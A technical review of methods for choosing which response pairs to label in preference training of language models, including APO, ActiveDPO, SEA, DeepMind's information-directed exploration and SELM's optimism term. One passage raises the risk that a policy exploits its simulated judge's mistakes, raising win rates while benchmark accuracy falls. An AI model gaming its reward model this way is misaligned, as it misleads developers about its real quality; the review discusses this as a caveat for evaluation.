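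Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do the opposite and ask for a label only when the gap is small. Their main experiment used a threshold of 1.5, so they asked for a label unless the model gave one response at least an 82% chance of being preferred. They train on the remaining pairs using the model's own predictions as labels.

If one model predicted the averages in the earlier table, Muldrew and colleagues' certainty rule would choose pair A, which has a gap of about 2.2. Ji, He and Gu's rule would have the model label A itself and send B and C to a labeler, so neither rule can select C alone.

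The DPO loss shows when each rule should work. Suppose the model gives the first response a probability p of winning, and raters really prefer it with probability q. A label for the first response pushes the model towards it with weight 1 − p, and a label for the second pushes the other way with weight p. The average push is therefore

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

The push can be as large as 0.9 when p is 0.9, but no larger than 0.5 when p is 0.5. In both cases, it is zero if p matches the actual split among raters. Choosing pairs with large gaps is therefore likely to help while the model is often confidently wrong, but unlikely to help later.

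Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on two models with about 800 million parameters, repeating each run nine times. GPT-4 both labeled the response pairs and judged the trained models. In writing positive movie reviews, the combined rule reached an 89% win rate against the starting model after 512 labels. Random selection reached 88% after 768, so the rule saved about a third of the labels. In summarizing Reddit posts, the certainty rule reached a 58% win rate against human-written summaries after 384 labels, and random selection reached 56% after 512. This saving is less certain because the standard errors are about one percentage point.

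Ji, He and Gu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of about 62,000 response pairs. Their method asked for 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with every label. This looks like a saving of almost half, but their other results suggest that the choice of questions contributed little:

- Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels barely mattered.
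- Without the self-generated labels, their rule scored at most 58.50, even with 43,000 labels from the dataset.
- The improvement came largely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score rose by 3.6 points. The average over the other five benchmarks fell by 0.3.

Self-labelling also carries a risk, because no outside label corrects the model's confident mistakes. When Ji, He and Gu lowered the threshold to 1.0, the method queried only 16,000 labels, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell to 20%, from 28% before any preference training.

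Ji, He and Gu prove a theoretical guarantee for a different algorithm from their practical method. This algorithm requests a label for a pair when its feature-based uncertainty is high. If rewards are linear in d known features and the best response always beats the others by at least Δ, the algorithm requests at most on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however long training runs. It requires the value of Δ in advance, and Ji, He and Gu say that the analysis does not carry over to their practical method.

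### Pairs unlike those already labelled

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents APO, a method that chooses the pair with the largest feature-space uncertainty, using the formula above. The paper motivates APO with an example in which choosing prompts at random fails.

The example has N prompts with two responses each. On all but one prompt, the better response scores 1 higher than the other on the first feature and the same on the second. On the remaining prompt, the better response scores 0.5 lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second. The true reward values both features, and the better response wins by the same margin on every prompt. If all the labels fall on the other prompts and favour the better response, the fitted reward depends only on the first feature and ranks the worse response higher on the remaining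 prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, this happens at least 98% of the time.

APO avoids the problem. With lambda set to 1, one label on an ordinary prompt lowers the uncertainty of the other ordinary prompts to 0.71, while that of the odd prompt stays at 0.94. So APO selects the odd prompt for its first or second label.

Das and colleagues measure the shortfall on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is a ten-thousandth as large, so the failure looks less serious. It matters more if the developer cares about rare prompts where a bad answer would do real harm than if they care about typical performance.

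APO's shortfall on the worst prompt also provably shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(T), where T is the number of labels. The bound includes a factor of sqrt(κ), and κ is large if raters' choices on some pairs could be almost certain. The example used to motivate APO needs very large rewards, which put κ at about 100 million. With 100 labels, sqrt(κ/T) is then about 1,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in that example, even though APO succeeds there.

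Choosing the most uncertain pair also increases the determinant of H the most, which shrinks the set of plausible reward functions fastest. Statisticians call maximizing this determinant D-optimal design, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that recent papers have adapted it to preference collection in several ways.

In their main experiment, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively, using preferences from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. When APO chose 10% of the pool to train the reward model, the resulting policy won 60% of comparisons against a policy that used the random 40%.

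A second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and conversations collected by Anthropic. When each method had 2,000 labels, APO again won 60% of comparisons. But Das and colleagues had built the training pool to contain extra near ties, so 56% of its pairs had a reward gap below 1, compared with about 43% in the source data. They built the pool this way to show the value of careful selection, and expected random selection to do badly on it.

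Both experiments selected from existing response pairs, so they don't show how APO performs when the policy keeps generating new responses. The practical version of APO also scores pairs using only fixed features and the pairs already chosen, not the raters' labels, so it could select every pair before raters label any of them.

In *ACTIVEDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) make the scores depend on the model being trained by using the same kind of distance with gradients of the implicit reward in place of the features. They derive the rule from a bound on the reward model's error that holds for very wide, fully connected networks, and argue that it extends to the transformers used in language models.

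A full gradient has one entry per model weight, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for LoRA adapters and compress each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Smaller projections did worse, and larger ones brought no further gain. They also scale all gradients to the same norm, because otherwise a response's length would influence its score. They update H after choosing each pair, which keeps a batch from filling up with near-duplicates.

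Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, three responses to each of 1,000 prompts gave 3,000 candidate pairs, and a reward model labelled the 50 pairs selected. With the same number of labels, models trained with ActiveDPO generally produced responses that earned higher rewards than those from models trained with random selection, APO or Muldrew and colleagues' rule. In one of the Llama-2 tests, however, its lead had mostly disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues do not report how many labels ActiveDPO saved.

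Some of ActiveDPO's advantage over APO could come from online sampling. ActiveDPO generated new responses in each round, while Lin and colleagues' version of APO kept the original ones, as Das and colleagues had.

In a separate experiment, two copies of Gemma were fine-tuned on different data and then trained on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other. This supports choosing pairs to suit the model being trained, but it is only one experiment with a small model.

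### Favouring responses that might be the best

Distance rules can spend labels on ranking two bad responses. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, avoid this by asking how uncertain the value of the best response is. For each response, they estimate upper and lower limits on its chance of beating a randomly drawn one. A prompt's score is then

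(highest upper limit) − (highest lower limit).

Suppose the first prompt has one response with limits of 0.7 and 0.8 and another with limits of 0 and 0.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1. The second prompt has one response with limits of 0.3 and 0.8 and another with limits of 0.2 and 0.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, so the method chooses the second prompt. The first prompt has the most uncertain response, but that response can't be the best one for its prompt, so learning more about it would not change what the model should say.

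After choosing a prompt, the method explores optimistically by comparing the response with the highest upper limit to a randomly drawn one. The policy it outputs at the end of training is cautious, picking the response with the highest lower limit found in any round.

Mehta and colleagues assume that the reward and the chance of beating a random response are smooth in the same mathematical sense. They prove that, if these functions are linear in d features, the shortfall on the worst prompt is at most proportional to d log(T)/sqrt(T) after T labels. Das and colleagues object that the smoothness assumption may not hold under the Bradley-Terry model. They also argue that comparing against a random response wastes labels, because the rater will nearly always prefer the other response.

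The second objection is especially serious for language models because a random string of words is nonsense. Mehta and colleagues' practical version therefore estimates the chance that a response beats one from the reference model. It uses dropout to estimate uncertainty and trains with DPO on the highest-scoring prompts in each large batch.

Mehta and colleagues compared this version with uniform selection in eight combinations of model and dataset. The models were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, and the tasks included dialogue, haiku and quiz questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. The active method usually had higher win rates late in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with large standard errors, because they could do only a few repeated runs. They give no figure for labels saved.

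*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that explores by acting on a randomly chosen plausible belief. Its system, SEA, trains an ensemble of reward heads. For each prompt, SEA samples a set of responses from the current policy, picks one head at random and selects the response that head scores highest. Different heads give their highest scores to different responses at first, but they converge on the same one as labels accumulate.

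How SEA chooses the second response depends on who provides the labels. If the raters are users of a live product, both responses should be good, so SEA draws another head and picks the response it scores highest. If the developer hires raters, it pays only for the label, even when a response is poor. SEA then picks the response for which the heads' preference probabilities against the first response have the highest variance. This variance is 0.16 for pair C and zero for pairs A and B.

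Liu and colleagues compared the two versions with a third rule that only maximises disagreement. The version for live products gave the best responses during training, and the pure disagreement rule gave the worst. The version for paid raters produced the best final model, followed by the pure disagreement rule. These results fit the earlier distinction between minimising regret and finding a good final policy, and suggest that a useful comparison contains one response that may be very good and another to test it against.

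SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online DPO to reach the same win rates when Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts and a reward model rated the summaries. Some of this reduction came from additional training on labels that the ensemble generated itself. In tests on the smallest model, active selection beat passive sampling even without those labels, and adding them improved the results further. The gain from active selection is not due only to more informative comparisons, because the first response in each pair is the best of several according to a learned reward, whereas passive sampling uses whatever the model writes.

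### How the reported savings compare

The savings below come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Selection rule | Models | Data | Baseline | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response entropy and large reward gaps | GPT-2, Pythia (about 800 million parameters) | Movie reviews, Reddit summaries | Random selection | About a third on reviews; less certain on summaries |
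| Small reward gaps, with self-labelling | Zephyr 7B | Existing chat responses | DPO on every label | 32,000 labels instead of 62,000 |
| Feature distance (APO) | GPT-2, Gemma 2B | Movie reviews, dialogue | Random selection | 5% of the pool beat 40% for reward accuracy on reviews |
| Gradient distance (ActiveDPO) | Llama-2 7B, Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B | Reddit summaries, long answers | Random selection, APO, large gaps | Higher rewards with equal labels |
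| Uncertainty about the best response | GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B, Llama-3 8B | Dialogue, Reddit posts, haiku, quiz questions | Uniform selection | Higher win rates with equal labels, but noisy |
| Thompson sampling (SEA) | Pythia 1B to 6.9B | Reddit summaries | Passive online DPO | 50% to 80% |

Muldrew and colleagues' rule has had the most independent testing, and its advantage has not held up well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter model but did about the same as passive sampling with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, the model trained with the rule learned quickly at first and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues found that the rule did worse than random selection on Llama-2, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similar result for a similar rule in online DPO with newer models. Lin and colleagues suggest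 that the rule helps early, when the model makes confident mistakes, but later selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. We should expect this if the average push from a label is q − p.

The labels in these experiments came from classifiers, reward models, language models or existing datasets, and nobody paid people for new ones. A reward model used as a rater always gives the same answer to the same pair, so it labels even a near tie like pair B consistently instead of at random. Rules that select near ties may therefore save fewer labels with human raters than they do in these tests.

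## Uncertainty-guided querying at Google DeepMind

Two studies from Google DeepMind report roughly tenfold reductions in the number of labels needed, more than any method in the comparison above. In 2024 the researchers used uncertainty to choose response pairs while the language model stayed fixed, and in 2026 they trained the language model at the same time. Both studies used another model in place of human raters.

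### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two for labelling. The researchers refitted the reward model after every 32 labels. To measure progress without training the policy, they took the response that the reward model scored highest out of 100 new ones and compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

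The simulated rater was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's human preference data, where it matched about 75% of people's choices. It drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so near ties produced noisy labels, as they would with people. Two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, about what we would expect if raters split 75 to 25.

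Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four selection rules:

- Passive exploration sends the rater two random samples.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax sends the pair whose predicted preference varies most across plausible reward functions.
- Double Thompson sampling, which SEA later used in its version for live products, sends the top-ranked responses of two randomly drawn reward functions.

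The plausible reward functions came from an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different reward function consistent with the labels so far. In this study, the index selected one of ten small networks, all of which took as input Gemini Nano's fixed internal representation of the prompt and response.

An ordinary reward model could give the same 50% prediction for pairs B and C in the earlier table. An epistemic network distinguishes them by also predicting how likely two labels on the same pair are to match. That probability is 50% for pair B and 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) for pair C. After 40,000 labels, the epistemic network was about as good as an ordinary reward model at predicting single labels and much better at predicting labels jointly.

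Double Thompson sampling did best. Passive exploration needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it picks comparisons that are informative about rewards, whether or not they help find good responses. In the earlier example with responses A to D, infomax would compare C with D, while double Thompson sampling would compare A with B.

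Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that ignored uncertainty, and double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin. All the win rates seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward models.

### Training the policy at the same time

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, let the policy change as labels arrived. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate good answers, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding and science. For each batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm works as follows:

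1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, sampling each token (a word or part of a word) from its five most probable options.
2. An epistemic neural network with 100 members predicts the rater's choice for each of the 120 possible pairs. The pair with the greatest variance goes to the rater.
3. The new labels update the reward model and the 100 members.
4. The reward model's predictions update the policy.

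Each ensemble member combines a small network with fixed random weights and a second network that learns from the labels. The fixed networks keep the members' predictions different on unfamiliar responses, as the weight penalty does in the ensembles described earlier. All the members share the reward model's backbone, so the ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

A separate output head supplies the reward estimate that trains the policy, so uncertainty affects only the choice of pairs to label. The policy gets no bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain, so the method combines active elicitation with passive exploration.

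The selection rule is the same infomax rule that fell behind double Thompson sampling in 2024, and Asghari and colleagues do not report a comparison between the two. Infomax may waste fewer labels in the new setting, because the policy that generates the candidates keeps improving and fewer of them should be bad. The policy also learns from more than the labelled pair, so that pair need not contain the best response.

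### The reinforcement signal and the moving anchor

When the algorithm compares a response Y with another response Y', the reinforcement signal for Y is

p − 1/2,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that Y wins. A positive signal raises the probability of Y and a negative one lowers it. If p is 0.9, the signal is 0.4 for Y and −0.4 for Y'. The signal always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so a single extreme reward estimate can't dominate the update.

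For each prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16. The algorithm then repeats the policy update on 64 further prompts, choosing every pair by estimated reward. One label therefore influences many updates through the reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, and their best version was only somewhat better than offline training.

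The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving away from an anchor, but the anchor is not the fixed reference model of standard RLHF. It is a running average of the policy's own weights:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy.

If η were 0.99, for example, the anchor would move about 63% of the way to a stationary policy in 100 updates. A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes. The guarantees for greedy sampling discussed earlier rely on a fixed reference model, so they don't apply here.

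### Performance collapse and the affirmative nudge

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate helped, but both gave worse results than the solution they settled on, which is to add a small positive constant ε to every signal:

p − 1/2 + ε.

They call this constant the affirmative nudge. If ε were 0.05, the two signals in the example above would become 0.45 and −0.35, so training would raise the better response slightly more than it lowered the worse one.

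It is not obvious why this should work. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on the average update if the responses are ordinary samples from the current policy. But the responses here are not ordinary samples, because the policy chooses only among its five most probable tokens and the algorithm then selects particular pairs. If we ignore the selection of pairs, the average effect of the nudge at each token is

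ε × gradient of log(total probability of the five most probable tokens).

So the nudge moves probability towards tokens that the policy already considers likely and away from all the others.

This suggests a possible cause of the collapse. When training lowers the probability of a losing response, other tokens must gain probability, including unlikely ones that the policy never samples during training. The reward model never scores responses containing those tokens, so nothing directly corrects the increase. The nudge would counteract this increase. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse, but they don't test this explanation.

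AsymRE, an algorithm from Meta, makes a similar change by lowering the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to adding a term that makes the policy imitate responses from an older version of itself. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* interprets the change as pessimism about rewards, where the policy trains as if its rewards were lower than the data suggest. If this interpretation also applies to the nudge, Asghari and colleagues' algorithm seeks out uncertainty when choosing pairs to label but updates the policy with slight pessimism about rewards.

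The theory does not explain why a small constant is enough. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, guaranteeing stability in this way generally requires a constant large enough to cancel the most negative reward. If the signal can fall to −0.5, ε would have to be 0.5, and training would then never penalize any response.

### An informative and an uninformative pair

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the selection rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce, cucumbers and other foods is positive or negative. From 16 responses, they picked the pairs with the lowest and highest variance:

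- The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."
- The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The two responses in the first pair give the same answer, so a label would reveal at most a preference about wording. The responses in the second pair give different answers, so the reward model could learn from a label which answer raters prefer.

The researchers produced this example before the ensemble had learned from any labels, so the disagreement came from random networks applied to the language model's representations. It mainly shows that the language model represents "positive" and "Neutral" differently. A person could probably guess which answer would win, since the prompt asked for positive or negative, but the reward model still has to learn this. Once it has, the variance should fall and the rule should select other pairs.

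In a second example, about an article on a 1933 gold order, the low-variance responses were two nearly identical sentences. The high-variance responses reached the same conclusion, but one supported it with a list of reasons and the other with evidence from the article. Labeling the high-variance pair would teach the reward model about style and reasoning, even though both responses answer the question correctly.

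### What online updating and query selection each contribute

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses for labelling | Pair sent to the rater | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | Random pairs |
| Periodic | Refreshed every 25,600 labels | Two random samples | Random pairs |
| Online | Updated after every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 | The labelled pair, and the best and worst of 16 by estimated reward |
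| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 labels | The pair with the greatest variance out of 16 | Similar to online |

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training on 200,000. That result reflects all of the algorithm's components together, and the paper's text gives no separate numbers for online updating and query selection. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the plotted results show that periodic and plain online training both help but do not match the information-directed algorithm.

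Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of query selection fairly well, because they use the same update rule and differ mainly in the ensemble and the pairs it selects. The information-directed version also has a larger output head for its reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head did not improve the other algorithms. The choice of pairs therefore seems to improve performance beyond what online updating achieves.

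The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the algorithms differ in more than how fresh their responses are. The online algorithm also has the affirmative nudge, and it trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline algorithm trains on random pairs. Some of the online algorithm's advantage could come from the larger quality gaps in its pairs. A fairer offline baseline would also train on the best and worst responses.

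The comparison with periodic training also depends on the number of labels. Periodic training first refreshes its responses after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it has not yet collected any labels on an improved policy. Asghari and colleagues report that refreshing more often helps, but their version retrains both models from scratch each time, which soon takes a lot of compute. Their results don't show how close a method that refreshes often with less compute could come. In Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO experiments, refreshing every 10 updates was almost as good as refreshing after every one.

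### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They did not run either experiment. Instead, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b take different values for each algorithm. If we set the two curves equal, the number of offline labels needed to match n labels from the efficient algorithm is proportional to n raised to the ratio of the two b values. The reported figures imply a ratio of about 2.2: as n grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the matching number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion.

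The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels stayed the same, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 430-fold with a ratio 10% lower and about 2,300-fold with a ratio 10% higher. The offline curve also has to extend about 5,000 times beyond the data, which consists of 200,000 training prompts with one label each.

The formula assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison against the starting model. This is doubtful, because all the win rates in the 2024 study levelled off. If the information-directed algorithm levels off before a million labels, the saving could be much smaller. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline labels would match the information-directed algorithm, and the ratio would be meaningless. The thousandfold saving is therefore a guess about how the two curves continue, unlike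 the tenfold saving, which was measured.

### One simulator as rater and judge

In the 2026 study, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback produced both the labels and the final win rates. If the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its win rate would rise even if people liked its responses less. The study reports no human ratings of the trained policies.

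*Random Is Hard to Beat* shows how misleading such win rates can be. When DeBERTa, a small reward model, supplied the labels and judged the results, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. The trade-offs were milder with stronger reward models. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger than the policy it judged, so such a severe failure seems less likely, but a second judge would be a useful check.

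The simulator also drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the model the learner assumes. This makes learning easier than it might be with people, whose choices may not follow from a single hidden reward.

Other researchers can't easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. Their prompts come from an internal collection, and they don't specify the size of the nudge, the weight of the penalty or the speed of the anchor.

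### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have published a reproduction of the full 2026 algorithm, but other groups have tested parts of the approach. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried infomax and double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open models supplied candidate responses, and a large language model judged the selected pair. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs with DPO.

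Infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than choosing pairs at random. They raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 and 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling did identify good responses, but it often paired two good ones, which gave DPO little to learn from. A variant that pairs a response likely to be the best with one likely to be the worst raised the average by 12.7 points.

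This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind results. DPO trains directly on the labelled pair, so the pair has to be both informative and a good training example. In Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, the label is used to train the reward model, which then selects the best and worst responses for training the policy. The policy therefore trains on pairs with a large quality gap even when the rater compares closely matched responses.

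But Melikidze and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the labels, and those results were also weaker than in the 2024 study. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, double Thompson sampling produced a less accurate reward model than random selection, and infomax about matched random selection. The two studies may have measured different abilities. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed a reward model that could find the best of 100 responses from one model, so labels on good responses were especially useful. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of comparisons, for which a varied set of labels may be better.

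*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which prompts need outside labels. It builds on SEA, Liu and colleagues' Thompson sampling method. Each member of the ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are divided, a reward model acting as the rater labels a pair of responses, and if the members mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, so the ensemble does not learn from its own guesses. Asghari and colleagues had listed prompt selection as a direction for future work.

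The baseline in these tests was passive online DPO, so the comparison leaves out the gain of online over offline training. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores at the end of training.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9 with 64,000 labels | 14.2 with 45,300 | 15.3 with 31,500 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8 with 64,000 labels | 11.5 with 45,300 | 11.7 with 27,300 |
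| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 with 38,400 labels | 44.4 with 27,300 | 44.4 with 18,300 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6 after 6,600 labels, which suggests that passive online DPO needs nearly six times as many labels to do as well. However, Singhal and colleagues trained that model only once per method, and without the length correction, AERO's score at that point was slightly below DPO's final one. On the smaller Llama model, they do not claim a clear winner between AERO and SEA.

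Part of the saving comes from the ensemble's own labels. To test whether the choice of prompts also helped, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. On the smaller Llama model, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than picking them at random at every label count they compared.

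## Adding optimism to the training objective

Asghari and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, but their policy got no bonus for writing responses of uncertain quality. A direct bonus would require an uncertainty estimate for every response the policy might write. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out that confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for neural networks, especially language models.

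In May 2024, three groups independently proposed adding a term to the DPO loss that produces optimism without an uncertainty estimate. The methods are SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) from Zhang and colleagues, XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) from Xie and colleagues, and VPO from Cen and colleagues. Each fits a reward to the labels while biasing it upwards. Xie and colleagues explain that this should help because the policy has found a good response if the optimistic estimate is right, and the label provides useful information if it is wrong. A later method, COPO, gives a bonus to responses that have rarely appeared in the data.

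### Preferring rewards with a higher maximum

Many reward functions can fit the same labels equally well, and SELM prefers the one whose best response has the highest reward. In its simplest form, it chooses r to minimise

loss(r) − alpha × max over y of r(x, y),

where the loss measures how badly r fits the labels and alpha sets the strength of the optimism. The response with the highest reward is then either really the best one or one that the labels say little about. In both cases it is worth showing to a rater.

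This version cannot work as it stands. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 100 to every reward leaves the loss unchanged and raises the maximum by 100, so the objective has no minimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the reference model's responses, which cancels any such constant. They also replace the single best response with the best policy under a KL penalty. The quantity multiplied by alpha becomes

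max over pi of [ average r under pi − average r under pi_ref − beta × KL(pi, pi_ref) ].

### Deriving the penalty on familiar responses

Solving for the best policy turns this into a simple addition to the DPO loss:

1. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is pi_ref × exp(r / beta) / Z(x), as before. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) − beta × log( pi(y | x) / pi_ref(y | x) ) = beta × log Z(x) for every response y. Averaged over the policy's responses, the left side is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The maximum is therefore beta × log Z(x), minus the average reward under pi_ref.
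2. Now replace r with the implicit reward, beta × log( pi / pi_ref ). Then exp(r / beta) is just pi / pi_ref, so Z(x) is the sum of pi_ref × pi / pi_ref over all responses. This is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, so beta × log Z(x) disappears.
3. What remains is minus the average implicit reward under pi_ref, which equals beta × KL(pi_ref, pi).
4. The part of this that depends on the policy is −beta times the average of log pi(y | x) over the reference model's responses.

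SELM therefore minimises

DPO loss + alpha × beta × (average of log pi(y | x) over responses from pi_ref).

The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model tends to give. All of the optimism comes from the subtraction, which looked like a technical correction for arbitrary constants. Without it, step 2 would leave a constant of zero and SELM would be ordinary DPO.

The usual KL penalty limits KL(pi, pi_ref), an average over the policy's responses, while the new term increases KL(pi_ref, pi), an average over the reference model's responses. The two divergences can differ a lot. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and the policy gives one of them 99.9% of the time. Then KL(pi, pi_ref) is 0.69, close to its maximum, while KL(pi_ref, pi) is 2.8 and grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving the other response approaches zero.

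### A case with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers: a usual one, a curt one, an excellent one and gibberish. The reference model gives the usual and curt answers 45% of the time each, and the excellent and gibberish answers 5% each. Beta is 1. Raters have compared only the usual answer with the curt one, and they preferred the usual one 80% of the time.

For these labels, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the usual and curt answers. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the usual answer four times as often as the curt one, regardless of how it divides the remaining probability among other answers. The table shows four policies with this ratio.

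| Policy | Usual | Curt | Excellent | Gibberish | DPO loss | KL(pi_ref, pi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stays with familiar answers | 72% | 18% | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Moves to the excellent answer | 40% | 10% | 45% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Moves to gibberish | 40% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nearly drops familiar answers | 0.8% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.50 | 4.02 |

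The ordinary DPO loss does not distinguish between the last four policies. The optimism term favours those that move probability away from the familiar answers, but its value is the same whether that probability goes to the excellent answer or to gibberish, so only labels can separate the two. Suppose the policy writes both, and raters prefer the excellent answer to the usual one 80% of the time but prefer gibberish to the usual one only 1% of the time. A single policy then minimises the DPO loss, giving the usual answer 59% of the time, the curt one 15%, the excellent one 26% and gibberish less than 0.1%.

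Before those labels arrive, nothing in the objective limits how far the policy can move from the familiar answers. Halving the probability of both familiar answers leaves the DPO loss unchanged and always increases their contribution to the KL term. Zhang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss eventually dominates as labels accumulate, but this requires labels that compare new responses with familiar ones. Until then, a small alpha, a short training run or an explicit bound on the policy has to limit the movement.

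### How the term acts during training

At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, KL(pi_ref, pi) is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The optimism term therefore has no immediate effect when averaged over all the reference model's responses. In practice, training uses a sample of those responses, and the term's initial effect comes from the responses that the sample leaves out.

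We can see this in the four-response case if the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer. Suppose the sample contains one usual answer and one curt answer. A gradient step on the optimism term lowers both scores by 0.05 times the step size and raises the scores of the excellent answer and gibberish by the same amount. If the sample contained all four answers in the reference model's proportions, these changes would cancel.

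The push on each missing response is proportional to its current probability. A real language model usually gives gibberish a far lower probability than a coherent answer, so gibberish should receive a much weaker push. An excellent answer that the model almost never writes would receive an equally weak push.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the term more favourably. They observe that DPO by itself tends to lower the probability of the reference model's responses and so favours unseen responses indiscriminately. They argue that SELM reduces this problem, because its extra term lowers the probability of responses from a low-reward policy, defined as the policy that minimises the implicit reward under a KL penalty. But their proof shows that this low-reward policy is always the reference model itself:

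pi × exp( −implicit reward / beta ) = pi × pi_ref / pi = pi_ref.

So the theorem restates that SELM lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, and it does not show that SELM can separate good unseen responses from bad ones. If anything, SELM strengthens the drift that the SELM paper criticises in DPO.

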